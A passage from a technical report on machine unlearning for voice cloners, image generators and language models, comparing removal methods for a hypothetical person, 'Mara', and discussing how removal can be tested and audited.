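The most reliable way to remove the influence of data is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch without it. Methods that need less computation succeed if the resulting model behaves like the retrained one. In the VoiceBox experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, retraining fully met the first goal, yet the model still cloned the ten removed speakers almost as well as before, with a similarity score of 0.687 compared with 0.708. Training the original model further on everyone else's recordings, which needs less computation,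 gave a score of 0.675.

For the second goal, the clone should resemble Mara no more than a stranger's voice does. Pairs of different speakers average 0.09 on the same recogniser, and the middle half of their scores lie between 0.02 and 0.17, so the clone should score in that range.

In voice cloning, deleting all information about a person conflicts with preventing the system from imitating her. A model that never trained on her speech could still clone her voice from a three-second sample, as it could anyone else's. To block only her voice, the system has to recognise it, so the model or the service around it must contain some information about how she sounds.

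The goals are more compatible for an image generator prompted by name. A Stable Diffusion model retrained without any captioned pictures of Mara would have little basis for linking her name to her face. But retraining is expensive, so developers look for ways to edit the existing model.

### Training a voice model to produce random voices

Kim and colleagues' main method, teacher-guided unlearning, trains the model to respond to a removed speaker's recording with someone else's voice. For Mara, it would work as follows:

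1. The developer copies the trained model. The original, or teacher, stays fixed while the copy changes.
2. The developer gives the teacher the transcript of one of Mara's recordings but no voice sample. The teacher reads it in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so the voice varies from one attempt to the next.
3. The copy receives the same transcript with part of Mara's recording. Training adjusts the copy to produce the teacher's speech instead of hers.
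4. About four in five training examples come from other people, and the copy trains on these in the usual way so that it can still clone them.

The method uses generated speech because the replacement has to match Mara's recording in wording and timing, and real recordings of other people almost never do. Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler version, sample-guided unlearning, which joins a removed speaker's recording to another person's and uses the second as the target. The table compares both versions with the alternatives.

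| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity, ten removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Training reversed on the ten | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushed away from its original output for the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
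| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The fourth row shows why similarity alone is a poor test. That model scored low for the removed speakers largely because its output was closer to noise than to speech. The teacher-guided model still produced clear speech, and its similarity score of 0.169 is at the upper end of the usual range for two different people. Listeners' ratings of similarity for the removed speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5.

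The method worked about equally well for one, three and ten speakers. It took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model, so it requires less computation than retraining, but still a lot. The edited model became slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings and produced less varied voices when it had no sample to follow.

Averages can hide occasional failures, which matter because an impostor can generate a hundred clones and keep the most convincing one. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) suppressed up to 15 speakers in another cloning system, StyleTTS2. They report that suppression was effective overall, but describe the worst cases as an unsolved problem when several speakers are removed.

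### Measuring whether the voices are random

A model that always lowered the pitch of Mara's voice by the same amount might get a low similarity score, but anyone could raise the pitch again and recover her voice. Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called spk-ZRF to detect such predictable changes. For each test sentence, they generate one clip with the edited model, using a removed speaker's recording, and another with the original model, using no recording. The measure is

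spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSD(P, Q).

P and Q come from the voice embeddings of the two clips, which a standard function (softmax) turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of p × ln(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × ln(q / m),

where m is the average of p and q. If P is (0.6, 0.4) and Q is (0.4, 0.6), both values of m are 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02, and this pair contributes 0.98 to the average. Kim and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a sign that the edited model's voices are almost as random as those the original model produces without a sample.

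The teacher-guided model scored 0.871 for the removed speakers. The original scored 0.846 even though it clones them faithfully, so the scale barely separates success from failure. A more basic weakness is that the formula compares each clip with one random voice and never compares the edited model's clips with one another. A model that always used the same average-sounding voice could therefore score higher than one that used random voices, because an average voice is usually closer to a random voice than two random voices are to each other.

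A better test would be to generate many clips from Mara's recordings and check whether they differ from one another as much as strangers' voices do. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In their plot of embeddings for eight removed speakers, the clips from different speakers' recordings are mixed together, with no separate cluster for each person.

### Steering the model at the time of use

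Lee and colleagues built TruS on F5-TTS, a flow-matching system, and it requires no further training. When someone supplies a recording of a person who has opted out, TruS changes the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while generating speech.

They first run the model with recordings of 30 other people and average the activations at each layer and each step of generation. The difference between Mara's activations and this average gives a direction that distinguishes her voice. TruS selects the layers and steps where her activations differ most from the average, and there it computes

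new activation = old activation − 1.2 × (old activation · direction) × direction.

The dot product measures how much of the activation lies along the direction. If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the dot product is 3. TruS subtracts 3.6 from the first number and leaves the second unchanged, giving (−0.6, 4).

Average similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in F5-TTS's training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people from another collection. The share of wrong words barely changed for the first group but rose from 2.0% to 3.3% for the second. The first group's score of 0.477 came from averaging 30 people. When Lee and colleagues averaged 10 or 50 instead, it was about 0.53, and they seem to have chosen 30 by looking at results for the same test speakers.

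TruS leaves everyone else's clones unchanged because the researchers switch it on only for people who have opted out. In practice, a service would have to compare each uploaded recording with stored recordings of those people. If the service missed a match, it would produce an ordinary clone. If it could recognise Mara reliably, it could refuse the request, which would protect her better than producing a voice that still partly resembles hers.

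### Is a similarity of 0.48 low enough?

Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the teacher-guided method on F5-TTS, using Kim and colleagues' released code. It reduced similarity for the removed speakers only to 0.510, compared with 0.169 in the original study. It also lowered the similarity of other people's clones from 0.678 to 0.549.

The difference in voice recognisers probably explains little of the gap, although the two studies appear to use different ones and their scores may not be comparable. Lee and colleagues' version of the sample-guided method scored 0.106 on their own recogniser, which shows that unrelated voices can score that low on it. Too little training is not an obvious explanation either, because the removed speakers' scores in Kim and colleagues' experiment fell sharply within the first tenth of the training steps. The method may suit F5-TTS less well than VoiceBox, or it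 may need different settings. The result suggests that a developer cannot assume the method will work equally well on another model.

A rough calculation shows how much of the original resemblance remains:

share remaining = (score after − stranger score) / (score before − stranger score).

The table uses 0.09 as the stranger score for VoiceBox. Lee and colleagues do not report a stranger score for F5-TTS, so the F5-TTS rows use the 0.106 from their sample-guided test.

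| Method | Speakers | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided, VoiceBox | In the training data | 0.708 | 0.169 | 13% |
| Teacher-guided, VoiceBox | Not in the training data | 0.678 | 0.186 | 16% |
| Teacher-guided, F5-TTS | In the training data | 0.657 | 0.510 | 73% |
| TruS, F5-TTS | In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 67% |
| TruS, F5-TTS | Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 68% |

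By this estimate, TruS leaves about two thirds of the resemblance, so its similarity score of 0.48 is too high to count as removal. That score would also pass the 0.45 threshold that PatientDesk AI uses to verify its customers' voices, though the company may use a different recogniser. A listening test could show that people no longer recognise the speakers, but Lee and colleagues report only automatic scores.

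Kim and colleagues successfully removed the voice of someone outside the training data, apparently in a test on a single speaker (second row of the table). This contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that earlier methods cannot handle such people. The methods actually differ in how much work each request takes. Teacher-guided unlearning needs more training whenever someone new opts out, which took 430 hours on two processors in Lee and colleagues' version, while TruS needs only one recording. This matters because most people who opt out of voice cloning will probably not have been in the training data.

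### Redirecting a name to a generic person

Concept erasure breaks the link between a name and a face in an image generator by making the model treat the name as a generic phrase, such as "a man". Stable Diffusion starts with noise and repeatedly predicts which part of the current image is still noise. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give a common training objective, which is to minimise

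‖new(name) − old(generic phrase)‖² + ‖new(other prompt) − old(other prompt)‖².

Here "new" and "old" are the noise predictions of the edited and original models. The first term makes the edited model respond to the name as the original responds to the generic phrase. The second term keeps its responses to other prompts the same. Some faster methods directly edit the matrices that pass information from the text to the image. One of these, UCE, takes about two seconds.

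Training on the name alone can leave the model able to depict the person in response to longer prompts, because the text encoder represents a name differently depending on the words around it. Pham and colleagues therefore put the name in many everyday contexts and pair "Henry Cavill waving", for example, with a generic person waving. The action is the same in both prompts, so training concentrates on the identity. They added this step to five existing methods and erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled the people named, from 0 to 100.

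| Method | Erased celebrities, without → with contexts | Other people, without → with contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6 | 7.0 → 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 |

The contexts improved erasure for every method, but UCE and ACE became worse at drawing other people. The right-hand column also shows how much the methods differ in their effect on other people. After standard AGE training, the model could hardly draw them, so its low score for the erased celebrities is weak evidence that AGE can remove specific people.

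Erasing a name protects Mara only from prompts that use it, and not from fine-tuning or reference photographs.

### The celebrity benchmark

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) edit only the text encoder. For each celebrity, they write ten prompts that name the person and, for each of these, five similar prompts that do not. A small program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt, while the encoder learns to make this impossible. Another term in the training objective keeps the encoder's output for prompts without the name close to the original.

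They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an existing benchmark that erases one, five or ten celebrities at once. Each test uses 250 images of the erased people and 2,500 images of 100 others. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a recogniser trained on famous faces, names the person in each image. Successful erasure means that it rarely names the erased celebrities correctly but still names the others. The benchmark combines the two results in a harmonic mean:

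score = 2 × (1 − E) × R / (1 − E + R),

where E is the share of images in which the detector recognises an erased celebrity and R is the share in which it recognises one of the others. A model that had lost the ability to draw anyone would have an R of 0 and a score of 0, even though its erasure was perfect.

TEA kept E below 1% in all three tests. R was 89.8% for the original model, 89.7% after erasing one person and 82.6% after erasing ten. GLoCE, another method, kept R closer to the original when erasing five or ten people, but the detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 5.2% of images. GLoCE also adds a separate module for each person and makes image generation about 20% slower. A public service might receive requests to remove many more than ten people.

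An image with no face counts as a successful erasure, so a method can do well by failing to draw a person. Farashah and colleagues therefore report how often the detector finds a face in images of the erased celebrities. It found one in at least 96.8% of images for TEA, above 98% for GLoCE and UCE, and between 66% and 74% for ESD. At least a quarter of ESD's images therefore counted as successful erasures without showing a detectable face. Counting only images with a face would remove this advantage.

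If the detector mistakes a portrait of an erased actor for a different celebrity, the benchmark counts the erasure as successful, although people might still recognise the actor. The detector also cannot identify Mara, who is not famous, so testing her removal would require her own photographs and the comparison with similar strangers described earlier.

### Damage to people who resemble the one removed

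Erasing one person can also make a model worse at drawing others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) attributes this to features that people share. The model's representation of the erased person includes information common to all faces, so a method that removes the whole representation also removes some of that common information.

Removing one person from a model can also remove information about faces in general. In a simplified example, two features describe each person. The first represents faces in general and the second represents what is distinctive about Mara. Mara is (3, 1) and a stranger is (3, 0). Removing everything along Mara's direction changes the stranger to (0.3, −0.9), which loses nine tenths of the general face information. Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, reduces this loss by giving less weight to features that are prominent in a set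 of people it should preserve. If these people have values of 9 and 1 for the two features, CARE divides Mara's numbers by those values to get a new direction, (0.33, 1). Removing everything along this direction leaves the stranger at (2.7, −0.9), with nine tenths of the general face information intact.

CARE applies this calculation to vectors inside the model and uses a gate to avoid affecting unrelated prompts. In a test with cartoon characters, erasing Snoopy with CARE changed images of Mickey Mouse less than erasing him with an earlier method. But when both characters were erased together, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than the earlier method did. Protecting what similar characters have in common may make it harder to remove several of them at once.

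*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) used dog breeds to measure how erasing one concept damages related ones. After the Chesapeake Bay retriever was erased with an earlier method called MACE, a classifier recognised other breeds in only 43% of images. The paper's own method finds closely related concepts and restores part of what the erasure removed from them. This raised the figure to 79%, but the classifier still recognised the erased breed in 16% of images, compared with none for MACE.

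*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about people. Its method also works on the text encoder, but does so when the model is used. It measures how strongly each word of a prompt points to the target person and removes only that amount, so a prompt about someone else should change very little. The method can respond to descriptions as well as names; "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did.

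The study erased eight public figures from the model and checked four related people for each. A face recogniser compared images from before and after the edit, and the average similarity was 0.160 for the erased people and 0.760 for the related ones. These averages come from only 38 and 56 images, respectively. The recogniser found no face in 20.8% of the images of erased people, so the edit sometimes removed the face as well as the identity. Even before the edit, the model's portraits of some people from different prompts had a similarity of only about 0.15, so for them a score of 0.160 after the edit would be weak evidence of erasure.

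The related people were mostly colleagues or rivals, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama and Lionel Messi for Cristiano Ronaldo. This choice suits a text-based method, because the encoder gives their names similar representations, but it doesn't test what happens to people who look alike. People with the same name face a more obvious risk, since a model that treats Mara's name as a generic phrase will do so for everyone who shares it.

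Removing a person's voice from a model risks impairing its ability to clone people who sound similar. To test this, Kim and colleagues selected recordings by other speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a removed speaker. The teacher-guided model cloned these people almost as well as the original model did, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637. This is encouraging, but recordings of the same person usually score between 0.57 and 0.76, so the test may have included few voices as similar as those of siblings. No method that relies on sound alone can block one person while still serving another who sounds exactly the same.

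A stored list of voices also produces more false matches as it grows. If 10,000 people have opted out and the recogniser has a false match rate of one in 1,000, a new customer's voice would match an average of ten people on the list, and the service would block or distort almost everyone. Even at a rate of one in a million, about 1% of customers would match somebody. Requiring a closer match would reduce these errors, but the service would miss more recordings of the people it is supposed to protect.

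### Removing knowledge about a person from a language model

Most work on removing people from language models concerns facts about them, and two benchmarks from 2024 are still in common use. *ICCU* (2026) describes one of them, TOFU, as containing 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also test the model on the remaining authors, real authors and general knowledge.

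The authors in TOFU are invented, so the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a second copy of the model on only the remaining authors, with little compute, and use it as the standard for exact unlearning. This makes TOFU a good test of the first goal, removing the influence of data.

RWKU uses 200 real celebrities whom the model learned about in pretraining. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, RWKU tests removal with fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions and nine kinds of prompt designed to bring out hidden knowledge. It also checks related facts that the model should keep. The setting is more realistic, but retraining a model for comparison would be too expensive, because it would mean repeating the pretraining without each celebrity.

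The edited model should answer questions about Mara roughly as accurately as it would guess the same facts for someone with a similar name. The made-up control names described earlier would provide this baseline. A score of zero would be the wrong target because a model can guess some facts from her name alone. If the edited model got every question about her wrong, it would be treating her name differently from other names, which could itself reveal that someone had asked for her removal.

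Neither benchmark closely matches a private person's situation. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that models have many connected facts about RWKU's celebrities but only sparse knowledge of TOFU's authors. Mara's case is probably closer to the second, but a model would have learned about her from scattered web pages in pretraining, not from 20 neat questions. The developer might not know which facts to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026) addresses this problem by testing forget sets built without access to the original data.

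Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists WPU, which covers the Wikipedia pages of 100 people, and LUME, which combines real and invented material and was the basis of a 2025 research competition. CLEAR (2025) adds artificial face images to TOFU to test models that handle both text and images. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines several benchmarks in one framework and adds membership inference tests. It also criticises TOFU for reusing the training questions in its evaluation, since a model may stop answering those exact questions but still answer reworded ones.

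Several studies from 2026 still use TOFU and RWKU, sometimes with harder settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), for example, removes ten of RWKU's celebrities in one run. RWKU has no set of people to preserve during training, so the researchers use ten other celebrities. That protects a few famous people, but it may do little to protect a lesser-known colleague of someone the developer removes.

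These benchmarks test what a model can state about a person, so a good result would not show that the model can no longer write like them. A developer could remove Mara's employer and birthplace from a model that still imitates her reviews. The prediction test described earlier for writing style could check whether the edit also affected this imitation. If the edit had removed something particular to her style, the model's predictions would get worse for her unpublished reviews but not for other people's. Even then, a user might get the model to imitate her by including samples of her writing in the prompt.

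## Can anyone verify that a person was removed?

A developer who tells Mara it has removed her from a model could mean several things, each needing different evidence. Anyone can check the weakest claim by prompting the model. The strongest claim is about how the model was made, and nobody can verify it from the finished model alone.

### Four claims and the access they need

| Claim | Access the tester needs | Evidence |
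|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts no longer produce her | The public service | Many outputs, scored against her real photographs or recordings |
| No tested input produces her | The public service for some tests, the model's parameters for others | Results from a stated list of stress tests |
| The model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without her data | The edited model and at least one retrained model | A comparison of how the two treat her data |
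| Nobody used her data to make this model | The training data and a trustworthy record of training | An audit of the whole process |

Claims lower in the table are stronger only as claims about data. A voice model retrained without Mara's podcast satisfies the last two claims but fails the first, because it can still clone her voice from a three-second sample. Mara needs the evidence in the first two rows if a developer promises that its model won't imitate her, and the evidence in the last two if it promises that it has deleted her data.

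Farashah and colleagues give the first claim a precise form. They define a model's risk as

risk = average, over a stated collection of prompts, of the chance that the output shows the person.

The number means little without the prompts used to measure it. A model could have a risk near zero for prompts containing Mara's name and a high risk for prompts describing her job and podcast. Farashah and colleagues' own method also leaves the part of the model that draws faces unchanged.

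### How much 250 images can show

Suppose a tester generates 250 images of Mara from ordinary prompts and recognises her in none of them. If the true rate of likenesses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. For 250 images the bound is 1.2%. At that rate, an impostor who generated 100 images would have a 70% chance of getting at least one likeness. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million images with no likeness.

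The celebrity benchmark from the last section uses 250 images of the erased people. When ten people are erased at once, an equal split would give each person only 25 images. If none of those 25 shows a person's likeness, the model could still produce it up to 11% of the time.

These figures assume that the recogniser never misses a likeness. If it detects only some of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × detection rate):

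| Share of likenesses the recogniser detects | Upper bound from 250 images | Likenesses per million images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 13,300 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 24,000 |

The 90% row is reasonable for clear portraits, since the benchmark's recogniser did about that well on images from the unedited model. The recogniser may do worse on the weak likenesses that an incomplete removal leaves. The tester could measure this by adding some weak likenesses that people recognise as Mara and counting how many the recogniser finds.

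False matches add up in large tests. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, three million images would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to check each one.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of prompts in the test. If all 250 images came from five prompts, the test would provide almost no evidence about a sixth.

### Stress tests

A stress test is a search for any input that makes the model imitate the removed person again, and passing one is weak evidence that the model would pass tests nobody ran. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six tests to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after removal with each of two methods, ESD and STEREO, using 50 pictures of each of three celebrities. Five tests were searches for other text that would make the model generate the celebrity, and two of these required access to the model's parameters. The sixth, also called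 TINA+, requires full access too and checks whether the model can still generate a picture of the celebrity with no text at all. The table gives the highest success rate in each group for Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, in that order.

| Test | After ESD | After STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Text tests without access to the parameters | 12%, 6%, 4% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Text tests with full access | 98%, 100%, 92% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
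| TINA+ | 96%, 98%, 94% | 94%, 46%, 64% |

An outsider testing the ESD model would have concluded that the removal mostly worked, but someone with the parameters could recover all three people almost every time. STEREO, which was built to resist text tests, passed all five, but TINA+ still recovered the celebrities in about half to nearly all cases. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods often cut the link between words and pictures without removing what the model learned about how a person looks.

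A success is evidence only if the test would fail on a model that knows nothing about the person. The researchers checked this on a network with random parameters. TINA+ never recovered Swift from it, but an earlier version of their test "recovered" her in 88% of cases, so a high score on that version proved very little.

A random network is a weak control because it can't draw anyone. TINA+ starts from a picture of the celebrity, and a model that draws faces well might reproduce a picture of someone it had never trained on, much as VoiceBox clones unfamiliar voices. The unedited Stable Diffusion also generated the target pictures, which may make them unusually easy for an edited copy to reproduce. A better control would use pictures of people who were certainly absent from the training data, scored with an ordinary face recogniser. If the edited model reproduced those people just as often,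 the 94% for Swift would not show that it had kept anything specific to her.

In *VisualErase*, the same team (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then designed a removal method to pass the new test. They paired 50 pictures of Swift with copies in which a synthetic, non-famous face replaced hers. They trained the model to move from the first picture of each pair towards the second, both with and without a prompt. Ordinary prompts then produced no recognised pictures of her. Across seven stress tests, the highest success rate was 8%, and TINA+ succeeded in 6% of cases.

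Some of these successes are probably recogniser errors. The researchers inspected the eight images counted as successes in the text tests and judged that none resembled Swift. They did not attribute the TINA+ successes to recogniser error. The percentages suggest there were 50 cases, which would mean three TINA+ successes. Three successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, and none in 50 with a rate of up to 6%.

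The result covers one celebrity, and the method trains the model on generation without text, which is what TINA+ tests. When the researchers removed Van Gogh's style using only the training with prompts, TINA+ recovered it in 66% of cases. Adding the training without prompts reduced this to zero. A new test from another team would show whether VisualErase removes a person more generally. To remove Mara, the method would also need pictures of her, perhaps including some that the developer never had.

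### Whether brief retraining brings the person back

None of the seven tests retrains the model, although anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. If a little training on other material restores what a developer removed, the information was probably still in the parameters. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by fine-tuning language models on some of the facts that had been removed from them, then asking about other removed facts that nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before the removal.

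The two groups of facts must be separate. Fine-tuning an image generator on Mara's own photographs would produce her likeness even if the model had kept nothing of her. A sound test for faces would remove Mara and several other people, fine-tune the model on pictures of the others, and check whether it can produce her likeness again. Alternatively, the tester could fine-tune the edited model and one retrained without her on the same photographs of her. If the edited model learned her face in far fewer steps, it had probably kept some of it.

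Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning chatbots on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce other authors' books. This supports the same conclusion, but it is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because the developers had suppressed the text with safeguards instead of trying to remove it from the parameters.

### Comparison with a retrained model

The usual formal standard is stricter than any list of tests. As *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines it, exact unlearning requires

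probability distribution of the edited model = probability distribution of a model retrained without the data.

The definition refers to distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data usually give different parameters. Editing must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, but an edited model doesn't have to match one particular retrained model. Approximate versions of the standard allow a small difference between the distributions.

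According to the same paper, these definitions generally can't be audited because the retrained model is usually unknown. A developer able to retrain a large model for the comparison could simply release that model.

On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, researchers do have a retrained model for comparison. For each question about a removed author, they calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a correct answer.

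The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the correct one gets 0.08, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the edited model's ratios with the retrained model's. It finds the largest gap between the two models in the share of ratios at or below any given value. Researchers usually treat the removal as successful if a gap that large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time.

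This test is easy to pass when there are few questions. Removing 10% of TOFU's authors gives 400 questions, and a gap of roughly 10 percentage points is enough to fail. Removing 1% gives 40 questions, and the gap has to be about 30 points. Removing a single author gives 20 questions, and the gap has to be about 45 points. An edited model could therefore behave very differently from a retrained model on questions about one removed person and still pass. A better test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the actual difference is smaller.

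*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) used a retrained model to check the removal of five speakers from a speech recognition system, which turns speech into text. The researchers trained one model on 100 speakers, then edited it to remove the five, and trained another without them. The membership test checked whether a person's speech, rather than a particular recording, had been in the training data, so it used recordings of the five that none of the models had trained on.

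| Model | Membership test, removed speakers | Membership test, other speakers | Words wrong, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 70.4% | 8.90% |
| Retrained without the five | 52.7% | 69.8% | 11.05% |
| Edited with the researchers' method | 52.6% | 74.8% | 9.55% |
| Training reversed on the five | 64.4% | 78.0% | 99.61% |

The edited model came very close to the retrained one on the removed speakers. Reversing the training made the system useless for transcribing them, yet the test detected them more easily than before. An auditor who looked only at its transcription errors would have thought the model had forgotten them completely.

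Comparing the original model with the retrained one also shows which layers can provide evidence that a speaker was in the training data. In the early layers, the membership test was more than 80% accurate on the removed speakers for both models, so a high score there does not show that a developer trained on someone. At the sixth layer, it was 75% accurate for the original model and 52% for the retrained one. Without a retrained model, an auditor could easily have mistaken ordinary differences between voices for signs of training.

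Removing speakers may have reduced privacy for those who had not asked to be removed. The test identified the remaining speakers more accurately after the edit (74.8%) than in the retrained model (69.8%). Ok and colleagues count a high score here as a sign that the edit did not affect these speakers, but it also means their presence in the training data is easier to detect. With only five people removed, the differences between methods are uncertain.

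Retraining without a person's recordings is a suitable standard for speech recognition because these systems don't imitate anyone. It is unsuitable for voice cloning. The VoiceBox model that Kim and colleagues retrained without ten speakers meets the standard by definition, but it still clones those speakers' voices. Their teacher-guided version doesn't clone the voices, but it would fail the standard because it treats the ten speakers' recordings differently from everyone else's.

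### When the developer controls the answers

A dishonest developer could make a model look as if it had forgotten Mara while keeping almost everything it had learned about her. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, simulated this with image classifiers, including one that recognises people's faces. They changed the answers a tester would receive, but not the models' internal representations of the pictures. Three checks based on those answers, including the likelihood-ratio membership test described earlier, accepted about 97% of the fake removals. When the fake removal covered a whole person in the face classifier, the acceptance rates ranged from 94.2% to 99.6%.

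Zhou and colleagues propose a check called RUV, which compares the insides of the original and edited models. To check the removal of Mara's photographs, it would measure four changes in how the models represent each one:

- which internal units respond most strongly to it;
- how far its representation has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same pictures;
- how closely it still fits with pictures of its own kind.

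RUV then measures the same changes in pictures that the developer was supposed to keep, since any further training shifts a model's representations a little. It accepts the removal if at least two of the four changes are larger for Mara's pictures than for the kept ones, by clearly more than chance would explain. It accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a whole category or person and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of fake removals.

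RUV can still accept an incomplete removal. In an experiment with pictures of objects and animals, the researchers carried out only three quarters of each request. RUV accepted 84% of these removals when the request covered a whole category and 65% when it covered individual pictures. A developer who missed a quarter of Mara's photographs might well pass.

The check also requires both models and a system that reports their internal states honestly. The fakes were designed to fool checks on answers, so the high rejection rate doesn't show how RUV would perform against a developer trying to fool it. The researchers argue that fooling RUV would be much harder, because the developer would have to make coordinated changes inside the model without making it less useful. But in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already divided existing checks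 into two types and found ways for a developer to pass both while keeping the information. All of RUV's results also come from classifiers, so it may not work as well on an image generator or a voice model.

### What the finished model can prove

Even complete access to a model's final parameters, or weights, would not prove that its developer had never used Mara's data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different training data can lead to the same weights. Training usually proceeds in small batches, and each step is

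new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch.

The gradient of an item is the change in the weights that would increase the model's error on it fastest, so a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to the batch's average gradient. In a model with a single weight, if Mara's photograph has a gradient of 6 and the other two pictures in its batch have gradients of 2 and 4, the average is 4. Three pictures of other people with gradients of 3, 4 and 5 also average 4. Both batches lead to the same new weight, so no one can tell from that weight which batch the developer used.

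A developer could forge a training log to hide that a model was trained on Mara's data. The log lists every batch and the weights after each step, so an auditor can repeat a step and check that it leads to the recorded weights. But a developer who has the real log could replace each batch containing Mara's data with one that doesn't and has almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With 1,000 pictures in a batch, the weights after the forged steps differed from the recorded ones by about one millionth. They also prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can make this error arbitrarily small. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to verify the procedure.

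Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an auditor can detect existing forgeries. Repeating an honest training step on different hardware also gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. A forgery goes undetected only if its errors are no larger than these rounding errors. The researchers measured both and found that the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with a strict tolerance would reject them.

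A perfect forgery may also be hard to find. Many batches have exactly the required average gradient, but most don't consist of valid pictures, because pixel values must be between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. The reply depends on a detailed log and an auditor who can repeat training steps, so it doesn't show that anything can be proved from the final weights alone. But it shows that a log is much more useful than Thudi and colleagues' argument suggests, at least until someone finds a better way to forge one.

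### Proofs and attested hardware

Training logs are vulnerable to tampering because the developer controls them, but cryptography and special hardware can protect them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes this vulnerability and both kinds of protection.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, which hides the data or weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. The proof then shows that a stated procedure turns the committed inputs into the committed result. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging training batches.

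*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an alternative that uses trusted hardware, meaning processors with a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The processor issues a signed report, called an attestation, that the expected unlearning program was loaded there. The auditor then has to trust the processor's maker instead of the developer.

Both approaches verify that a procedure took place, but not that it removed Mara. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), a customer has a personalised copy of a provider's model and proves to the provider that they have applied an agreed unlearning operation. The proof guarantees that the new weights are what the operation produces from the old ones. If the operation only weakens the link between Mara's name and her face, the proof will still be valid. It also cannot show that anyone destroyed the old weights, which the paper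 treats as a separate problem.

Similarly, a proof about training data can show that a developer trained only on a committed collection of files and that certain files were not among them, but it doesn't rule out a cropped copy of Mara's photograph or a press photograph of her with no name in its caption, because those are different files. Thudi and colleagues point out that verified computation would need to be combined with controls on where the data came from. For Mara, an auditor would have to search the committed collection for her face and voice, using recognisers that make errors, and confirm that the public service runs the certified model. Thudi and colleagues expect such checks to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could carry them out.

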